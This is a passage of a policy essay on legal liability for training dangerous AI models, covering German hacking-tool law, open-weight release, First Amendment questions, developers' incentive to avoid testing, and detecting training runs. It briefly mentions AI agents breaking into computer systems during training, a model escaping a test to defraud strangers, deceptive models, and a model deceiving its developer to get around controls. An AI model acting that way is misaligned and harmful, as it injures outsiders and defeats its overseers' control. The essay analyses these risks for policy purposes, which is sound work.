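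Even the remaining gap may have other causes. Morse, who worked on the original rules at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, points out that the study didn't account for the kind of research or the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-containment experiments. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding had risen sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001, and new money often pays for buildings and equipment years before it produces papers. That might explain why anthrax research became so much more expensive than Ebola research under the same laws. Or Ebola laboratories may already have had such strict containment that the new rules added less.

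Surveys suggest that the rules placed some burden on researchers. In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of the researchers who answered one survey said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Many also worried that an accidental violation would harm their careers.

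The study is useful evidence about licensing AI research, but weak evidence about strict liability. The American rules required registration and punished people who knowingly ignored it, so a careful scientist could learn how to comply. The growth in papers is also less reassuring because the government was spending heavily on the field. A university AI safety group would face a new offence without similar funding. The study also couldn't count experiments that scientists decided not to attempt.

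### German security researchers

Germany's offence of making hacking tools is closer to AI in that it applies to software. The law took effect on 10 August 2007, and by 22 August Dark Reading's *Hacking Germany's New Computer Crime Law* (2007) named several researchers who had withdrawn their work in response. Stefan Esser, an expert on the programming language PHP, took down the demonstration attacks he had published to prove that flaws in it were real. Thierry Zoller removed a tool for testing Bluetooth security. The website Phenoelit gave its list of default passwords to an American site. HD Moore, the American creator of the testing tool Metasploit, said he was staying out of Germany.

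Reactions varied. Zoller's employer later put the Bluetooth tool and some of its source code back online to test the law.

*German hacker-tool law snares...no-one* (Rasch, 2009) reports no prosecutions under the provision in almost two years. Many security companies had announced that they were leaving Germany, while criminals' tools were as common as ever. In May 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted the offence narrowly, excluding tools with both good and bad uses. *Repercussions of bad German laws on security research* (2009) describes a blogger who tried to download one of Esser's demonstrations that September and still found only a notice explaining why Esser had removed them.

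The worry persisted for many years after the court's decision. *White Hat Hacking in der Forschung* (2022), from HGI, a security institute in Bochum, quotes the criminal law scholar Sebastian Golla as saying that researchers have little reason to fear a conviction for using such tools. But prosecutors might investigate them at length before dropping a case, and a scientist who isn't a lawyer can't easily judge the risk. The institute reports flaws only to manufacturers that have clearly accepted the usual responsible disclosure procedure.

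Some of this caution comes from a different offence, gaining unauthorised access to data. In 2021 the researcher Lilith Wittmann found that a campaign app exposed the personal data of more than 18,000 Christian Democratic Union volunteers. She reported the flaw, and the party filed a criminal complaint against her but later apologised. In a separate case, a court convicted a programmer who had found a flaw in software from the company Modern Solution. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026) attributes that conviction to the tools offence, but heise online's *CCC* reports that it was for unauthorised access.

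A 2024 German reform bill would have protected security researchers who access data to find flaws, but it left the offence covering hacking tools unchanged on the ground that ethical hackers lack criminal intent. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2024), Germany's society of computer scientists, replied that researchers may struggle to prove their good intentions, especially while still preparing a test. The law had not changed by August 2026. Petersen and colleagues report that volunteers who fear prosecution report flaws to a federal agency or a hackers' club instead of the manufacturer, and that these bodies have more reports than they can easily handle.

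Nobody has counted how much research Germany lost, and people who oppose a law are likely to publicise its worst effects. But the named withdrawals happened, under an offence that requires preparation for a crime and then carried a maximum sentence of one year. An offence of creating a dangerous model, with no mental element and a 20-year sentence, would surely frighten more people.

### Arguments for and against publishing weights

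Outside researchers can do much more with a model's weights than with access through a website. Ramakrishnan gives the example of interpretability research, which studies how a model produces its answers and usually requires direct access to its internal workings. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that companies often retire the models they sell, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. A hospital can also run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone.

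Supporters of open-weight release expect it to help small companies compete and to prevent thousands of products from depending on the same model, with the same faults. The competition argument is plausible but unproven. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the effect of open weights on competition and market concentration a key gap in the evidence. Researchers who want to trace a model's biases may also need its training data, which publishing the weights doesn't provide.

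The main argument against publishing weights is that a developer can't take them back. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but Ramakrishnan writes that they haven't succeeded and may never succeed. He also thinks hostile governments could use American weights for military or intelligence work. But wide use of American models might give the United States more influence over international standards.

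Kapoor and colleagues judge the danger of a release by its *marginal* risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other tools. In 2024 they found that studies of most kinds of misuse hadn't measured this properly. They thought the marginal risk was low in some cases, including automated searches for software flaws.

That conclusion about software flaws now looks out of date. Even after Moonshot's cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than its predecessor. The marginal risk is large compared with the previous open model, but it may be small compared with the best closed models, depending on whether an attacker could have used those despite their filters and monitoring.

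Marginal risk can also mislead when releases follow one another quickly. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last, every release may look acceptable, but after 20 releases the danger is about 6.7 times the original level (1.1^20). The *International AI Safety Report* recommends first setting a tolerable level of total risk, then measuring each addition against it.

The political argument sharpened in 2026. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the website software Drupal, recounts an Axios report that American officials had considered measures that could restrict companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting to ban them. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety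 tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The essay favours publication by default and would make each party responsible for the decisions it controls. A developer would be responsible for training and release, and a company that connects the model to a database would be responsible for what it lets the model delete. A government could block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, the author had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that point, but expected one to do so eventually. This division of responsibility is sensible, and a harm-based rule on training is compatible with it as long as courts can make the other parties pay their share.

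### How liability affects the choice to publish

A harm-based rule on training applies whether or not the developer releases the model, but it still has some effect on the decision to publish.

Suppose a developer has a finished model. Using it internally will cause an expected $2 million of harm to outsiders, and the risk of theft adds another $3 million. Selling access would add $4 million of harm by customers. Publishing the weights would add $12 million of harm by people who download them, but would remove the $3 million from theft because the weights would already be public.

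| Choice | Liability under a release-based rule | Liability under a harm-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model private | $0 | $5 million |
| Sell access | $4 million | $9 million |
| Publish the weights | $12 million | $14 million |

Publishing the model instead of keeping it private costs the developer an extra $12 million under the release-based rule and $9 million under the harm-based one. The difference comes entirely from theft, so the two rules would discourage publication equally if the model could not be stolen. The $2 million for internal use doesn't affect the decision, because the developer pays it whether or not it publishes.

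The harm-based rule has a clearer advantage when the developer is deciding whether to keep a powerful model private. Under the release-based rule, a developer that keeps its model private owes nothing even if the model is breaking into other people's computers, whereas it would owe $5 million under the harm-based rule.

Publishing is still the most expensive choice in both columns, mainly because the developer can't correct mistakes. Suppose a developer discovers after two months that its model encourages some users to harm themselves, at an expected cost of $1 million a month. If the developer sold only access, it can fix or withdraw the model and owe $2 million. If it published the weights and people use the old copies for two years, it may owe $24 million, provided victims can trace the harm.

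Ramakrishnan's objection about benefits that a developer can't charge for is especially strong here, because an open developer gives most of the benefits away. If publishing the model in the table gave other people $50 million of value and earned the developer $5 million, publication would be well worthwhile for society, but strict liability would discourage it. A grant for publishing useful models could help. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes, as Tsalidis's bill does, would also relieve developers of ordinary claims, but it would leave open developers exposed to the rare claims that could bankrupt them.

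Under a creation-based rule, publishing a model wouldn't change whether its developer was guilty of making it, but it would give prosecutors the evidence. Developers of borderline models would have a strong reason to keep them secret, so outside researchers would lose the chance to study the models that most need examining.

### Exemptions for research

Exempting small training runs is the simplest way to protect universities, and it works well if developers are liable only when a model causes harm. It is less reliable if they are liable for creating a dangerous model, because a legislature that wanted to cover small dangerous models would have to lower the size threshold or abandon it. Hubinger's deceptive models and Betley's altered GPT-4o took little computing power to create, but training the original GPT-4o took far more. Legislators should therefore specify whether the computation used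 to train the original model counts toward the threshold.

An exemption based on purpose would fit safety research better, but the German experience shows that purpose is hard to prove. A frontier laboratory can also describe almost any training run as research. One solution would be to exempt experiments that add a bad trait to an otherwise legal model without substantially increasing its abilities. The researcher could file a short description beforehand, keep the model off the internet and delete it afterwards. This would cover both experiments, and a company couldn't use it to build a more powerful model. The filing should be a notice rather than a request for permission, since pathogen researchers complained about slow approvals, among other things.

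Tsalidis's bill instead exempts accredited institutions of higher education, but the exemption has almost no effect. The bill makes only frontier developers liable, so a university that has never conducted a run of more than 10^26 operations is already not liable. If a university does conduct such a run and its own model causes a catastrophe, it fails the bill's "independence conditions" because it is itself the developer. In practice, the compute threshold protects research under this bill, and it protects independent safety groups and hobbyists just as well.

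For the university exemption to matter, a legislature would have to exempt universities even when they are frontier developers. That would be unwise, because a victim's injury is no less serious when a university trained the model, and companies would have a reason to move their riskiest training runs to universities.

The bill may also discourage academic research, because a developer that can be liable for what others do to its model may refuse to share weights with universities. A better rule would protect a developer from liability when it gives weights to a qualified research group under agreed security conditions, and would make the group responsible for what it adds to the model.

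### Training abroad

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American rule might mostly discourage American publishers from releasing weights. Users who wanted an open model would download a Chinese one such as Kimi instead, and anyone harmed by it would have to sue a company whose assets are largely beyond the reach of American courts.

A developer couldn't escape a harm-based rule just by training its model abroad. If California adopted Tsalidis's bill, a Californian company that trained its model in Singapore would still owe damages for a catastrophe that injured Californians. A foreign company with large sales in the United States would also have assets for victims to claim. The rule is weak against developers that publish weights from abroad and have no American business.

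A creation-based rule is easier to escape because countries mostly punish crimes committed on their own territory, so a developer could train in a country without the offence. Congress could extend the offence to Americans abroad or ban imports of the weights, but these measures may achieve little. Phenoelit's password list, for example, moved to an American website, where Germans could still read it.

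The pathogen study is evidence against relocation, since American anthrax and Ebola research grew under stricter rules. The scientists doing that research needed federal grants and specialised buildings that they couldn't take with them. A frontier developer with billions of dollars in American data centres is in a similar position, at least for a few years. A small team that rents its computers can move much faster, so relocation would probably begin with the developers least able to cause a catastrophe.

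This is a reason to seek agreements with other countries and to focus American law on abilities that foreign open models don't already have, but it is a poor reason to reject liability altogether, because a company that stays in the United States can still injure people there.

### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

American constitutional law may treat training a model, keeping its weights and publishing them differently. Publishing has the best claim to protection.

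Much of the argument comes from two cases about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method he devised, but export rules required a government licence. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The panel stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules and the court never issued a final ruling.

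*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is therefore better authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a way of exchanging ideas about programming. But the court added that the government may regulate what code *does* if the rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2001 another appeals court used similar reasoning to uphold an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.

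Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, but they mostly share weights so that computers can run them.

He is probably right about most releases. The best reply is that some researchers learn how a model works by measuring and altering its weights. A court could protect a laboratory that sends weights to another for study without giving everyone a right to publish them. A law that required a licence before any publication would be the most vulnerable, because it would work much like the scheme in *Bernstein*.

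Training is further from speech, and a limit on computing power applies whatever the model may later write, so a court would probably apply at most the test from *Junger*. The result could differ if a statute defined forbidden models by what they say. Tennessee's original bill would have punished people for training a chatbot to offer emotional support, and a court might well have treated that as a restriction on content, which governments can rarely justify. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is itself speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida said she was not ready to hold that it is at that early stage of the case.

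Storing weights on a server doesn't communicate anything. But a ban on possessing them would stop people from receiving what others had lawfully published, and the First Amendment gives some protection to readers as well as speakers.

Damages under a harm-based rule raise the fewest First Amendment problems when the injury comes from what a model does. A company whose agent wipes a hospital's records can't easily claim that it was expressing an idea. A developer would have a stronger defence if the injury came from the model's words, as when it persuades a reader to do something dangerous.

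## Compliance, detection and the incentive to test

Whichever rule a legislature adopts, a developer has to know what to do at each stage of a training run, and an authority has to find out that the run is happening. Both depend heavily on the developer's own tests and records, but liability can discourage the developer from producing them.

### From the forecast to the deleted file

Suppose a laboratory plans a training run of slightly more than 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the run would occupy about 13,000 chips for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $56 million.

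| Step | What the laboratory can know | Main cost | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast abilities | The size of the run, but only roughly what the model will be able to do | $560,000, if small trial models use 1% of the computation | A dated prediction |
| Notify an authority | The planned size, dates and sites | A few days of staff time | Proof that the run took place |
| Test during training | Whether the model passes particular tests with particular tools | Chip time and specialist staff | Dated scores |
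| Pause the run | Whether its staff can stop it | $620,000 a day if the chips stand idle | Logs, and messages explaining the decision |
| Secure the weights | Where its own copies are | Slower work for its researchers | Records of who opened the files |
| Alter the model | Whether the scores fall | More training and another round of tests | Versions from before and after the change |
| Delete the model | That it wiped every copy it had listed | Up to $56 million of wasted training | A deletion record, but no model to examine |

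A plaintiff can use the forecast against the laboratory whether or not it mentions hacking. If it does, the danger was foreseeable, and if it omits hacking, the plaintiff can argue that nobody looked for the danger.

Abilities can appear between tests. If the laboratory saves 300 checkpoints and tests only the 100th, 200th and 300th, an ability that appears at the 240th will go unnoticed for a fifth of the run. Testing more often shortens this delay, but a low score never proves that an ability is absent.

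A large company can afford to pause. A two-week pause, the same length as OpenAI's after its July break-in, would cost this laboratory about $8.7 million, or less if it had other work for the chips. Altering the model is less reliable. Moonshot's cuts removed only about a sixth of the hacking ability that its extra training had added, and anyone who has a model's weights can often train a missing ability back in.

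A law that orders prompt deletion of a model could destroy a victim's case, because a stranger whose server was damaged by an agent during a training run may need the model to prove it. After an incident, the laboratory should have to keep its logs and give the authority a sealed copy of the weights before deleting anything else.

### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their models. A developer that tests thoroughly can cite its diligence in court, but its records may also help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the injury. The records may also show that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive not to test, but regulators can often order them to test or to disclose what they find.

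The temptation to avoid testing is greatest under an offence that requires knowledge. The laboratory whose model could shut down hospital networks would have become guilty of knowingly possessing it on 1 April, when it ran the test. A competitor with an equally dangerous model and no test results would have been innocent, unless prosecutors could prove wilful blindness.

Dropping the knowledge requirement doesn't remove the disincentive to test. Under a strict offence of creating a prohibited model, a laboratory that tested its model and one that didn't are both guilty, but prosecutors may be able to prove it only against the one that tested. Under a strict harm-based rule, victims don't have to show what the developer knew, but evidence of knowledge can still raise the damages. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of causation also becomes more harmful to the developer, since a victim who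 can prove causation has won most of the case. He concludes that strict liability would be a partial solution at best.

Wendy Wagner described a similar problem in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). A cancer patient who sues a chemical company must prove that the chemical can cause that cancer. If the company never studied the question, there may be no evidence either way, and the patient loses. The company therefore has a financial incentive not to do the research, which costs money and may produce evidence against it.

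The comparison with AI is imperfect because a cancer may take 20 years to appear, while a computer break-in often leaves traces within hours. Outsiders can also test a released model themselves, as Irregular did with Kimi K3. But they can't test an unreleased model without its developer's help, so not knowing a model's dangers protects its developer best before release, when a rule on training matters most.

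Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. They cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and concluded that good records could significantly reduce a nuclear operator's exposure to liability and make insurance easier to obtain. The argument is convincing for negligence, where records of care can win the case. Under strict liability such records are no defence, although they may still lower insurance premiums and help the company avoid punitive damages.

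An example shows how a developer might weigh these effects under a strict harm-based rule. Suppose a test costs $1 million and there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw. A flawed model will cause an expected $50 million of harm, but a developer that finds the flaw can halve that for $5 million. Victims have a 40% chance of proving causation without test records and an 80% chance with them. On average, skipping the test costs the developer

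0.1 × $50 million × 0.4 = $2 million,

while testing costs it

$1 million + 0.1 × ($5 million + $25 million × 0.8) = $3.5 million.

The developer skips the test, even though it would have reduced the total cost to everyone, including victims who never win compensation, from $5 million to $4 million.

### Rewarding developers that look

In the example, a legislature couldn't fix this just by keeping test results out of court. Victims would have a 40% chance of success whether or not the developer tested, and the developer would still save half a million dollars by not testing.

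Wagner's proposed remedy works better. Courts would presume causation when a manufacturer has failed to do basic safety research, and the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise. The table is based on the assumption that this would raise victims' chance of success against a developer that skipped the test to 80%.

| Rule | Developer's cost if it skips the test | Developer's cost if it tests |
|---|---|---|
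| Victims can use test records | $2 million | $3.5 million |
| Courts exclude test records | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Victims can use test records, and courts presume causation if there was no test | $4 million | $3.5 million |

The presumption helps only after an injury, so the law should also require tests at set points during training and fine developers that miss them. Because a developer could comply by testing badly, outside testers should choose and run some of the tests.

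Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that don't look for harm, don't disclose it or don't hire independent investigators. Directors who hadn't hired such investigators might have to pay victims personally after a catastrophe. He doubts that any such change could fully counteract the incentives that liability creates, so he also favours direct regulation.

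Confidential reporting can still make developers more candid with the authorities, even if it doesn't persuade them to test. American law on air crashes offers a good compromise. Plaintiffs seeking damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, but they can prove the same facts from other evidence. An AI law could similarly keep a developer's report to the authority out of court while letting victims use the logs and test scores.

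Any ban on possessing dangerous models also needs a grace period. For the hospital-hacking model, 24 hours to isolate the weights and report them, then 30 days to delete them or hand them over, seems workable. The grace period should start when the test ends, because starting it when a director reads the results would give directors a reason to delay reading them. It should protect only secure storage, so that a company couldn't use the model during the 30 days.

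Reduced penalties for disclosure already work in aviation. An American pilot who accidentally breaks a flight rule and reports it to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. A similar discount for AI developers should apply to fines and punitive damages but not to compensation, because a victim's losses are the same whether or not the developer disclosed the problem.

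The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would exempt a developer from liability for critical harms if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill's synopsis lists publishing the protocol as a condition, but not following it. The bill would therefore protect careless developers that had published both documents.

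Ball asks for more in return for his proposed immunity from claims over customers' misuse. A private body would audit the developer every year and could withdraw its certificate, and the immunity wouldn't cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

### Ball's objection to liability

Ball proposes certificates partly because he thinks any liability regime for frontier development would probably become strict in practice for open-weight models, whatever the statute said. A company that publishes its weights gives up control over how people use them, so a plaintiff can always name a precaution that the company failed to take.

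Ball doesn't claim this about closed models, but two of his other arguments suggest that their developers would struggle to escape liability too. Negligence depends on what a defendant could reasonably foresee, and a company that sells general intelligence could foresee almost anything people do with it. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm.

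Ball's argument about open weights has some force, but negligence law requires only reasonable precautions, and a court can decide that the benefits of publishing a model justified the loss of control. Jurors may be unwilling to accept that after a disaster. If they usually refuse, an explicitly strict rule would change less for open developers than its critics fear, and it would be more predictable. Under either rule, a developer that expects to lose no matter how careful it was has little reason to keep detailed records of its care.

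He mainly objects to holding developers liable for what their customers do. He thinks a developer probably should be liable if its model escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. His argument therefore hardly applies to a rule limited to harm during training and testing.

### Finding a training run

A training run of more than 10^26 operations is hard to hide completely. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 13,000 chips need 26 megawatts, roughly the demand of 20,000 American homes. Total electricity use shows only that a data centre is busy, but the pattern of use can help identify pre-training, which draws fairly steady power day and night, while demand from customers rises and falls. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it consists of running the model, which can look like ordinary use from outside. It is also the stage of training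 when agents are most likely to break into computer systems.

Cloud companies know who rented how many chips and for how long. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training certain powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports would not cover developers that own their chips, and the authority would have to compare reports to detect a developer that divided its order among several cloud companies.

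Records of chip sales could fill part of that gap, but buyers resell chips and smugglers move them. Ball cites substantial evidence that advanced chips reached China despite export controls. Manufacturers could also build monitors into chips to examine what the chips compute. Ball thinks this would put a government-mandated security flaw in every frontier chip, and at worst a back door for surveillance.

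Developers can also spread a training run over several places. Ten 2.6-megawatt sites would attract much less attention than one 26-megawatt site. Long-distance connections slow training, but Ball notes that people have already trained modest models on scattered machines. Curl and Rozenshtein acknowledge, as a wider trade-off, that policies that decentralise AI may make enforcement harder. A run abroad might leave no American record except the purchase of the chips.

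Small fine-tuning runs are nearly impossible to detect this way. Removing a model's safeguards with 3 × 10^19 operations would take a single chip about eight hours. An authority would instead have to find the altered model, probably after somebody had published or misused it.

Employees can report things that electricity meters don't record, such as a test that managers cancelled. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the new Illinois law gives them confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protection. But in the version the state Senate passed, a "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a data-centre technician who noticed an unreported training run might not qualify.

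Resident evaluators can look for problems without waiting for an employee to complain. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Working with internal information in November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its own estimate of that acceleration, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

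Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. Ramakrishnan warns that evaluators who depend on developers' cooperation have strong reasons not to jeopardise it, and that many of them used to work for the companies they evaluate. A developer with something to hide is also unlikely to invite evaluators in.

### What three states require

Of the three state laws on frontier AI, only California's SB 53 is in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

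| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company first comes under the law | When it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations planned | Same as California | When it starts training such a model |
| Filing before a large company may develop a model | None | Disclosure statement | Disclosure statement |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Usually every three months |
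| Public report on a new model | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law's penalties and says that only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

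Training therefore brings a company under all three laws, but most public disclosure happens at deployment. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties that don't depend on release. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, requires them to publish a framework covering the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. Each company sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and none of the three laws makes it unlawful to train a model that exceeds them.

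The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest to a rule triggered by training. It forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains almost the same prohibition. But New York's statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. It lasts up to two years if nothing important changes, and in that time the developer could begin any number of training runs without telling the state.

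The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. In all three laws, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief stole the weights of a model capable of hacking hospitals, the developer might have nothing to report until a patient was hurt. Only one of the four categories of incident requires neither an injury nor catastrophic damage. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify.

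New York's law expressly gives victims no right to sue over violations, though it leaves their other legal claims intact. These laws therefore produce information and fines, but victims have to seek compensation through ordinary tort law.

Congress may move the focus of regulation back to release. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in September that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could, depending on the final wording, eliminate the New York and Illinois filings, the only ones the three laws require before development.

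### A licence or a notice before training

Under a licensing system, an agency would decide before a training run began whether it was lawful. Like an insurer, the agency couldn't examine a model that didn't exist yet, so it would have to judge the developer's planned precautions.

The main cost is delay. If the agency took 30 days to decide and the laboratory had already rented its chips, the wait would cost about $19 million. Large companies could plan around the delay more easily than small ones. Ball also points out that developers now update their models' weights almost weekly, so a separate licence for every new version would be unworkable. He would regulate the company as a whole instead.

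A duty to give notice is much less burdensome. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned to start within six months. It never finalised the rule. Notice alone doesn't stop a dangerous run, but a legislature could give the authority two weeks to object if important precautions were missing, and let the developer start if the authority didn't respond. New York and Illinois could adapt their disclosure statements to include each large run's size, dates, sites, network access and testing schedule.

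I think requiring notices is a better first step than requiring a full licence, provided the authority has enough expert staff to read them. California is already considering part of the question. By January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how easily a company can tell before training whether the definitions will cover it, and whether outsiders can check.

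A notice requirement also avoids much of the problem with incentives to test. A developer knows how large a run it is planning whether or not it has tested anything, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. If it fails to file, the authority can fine it without proving what it knew about the model.
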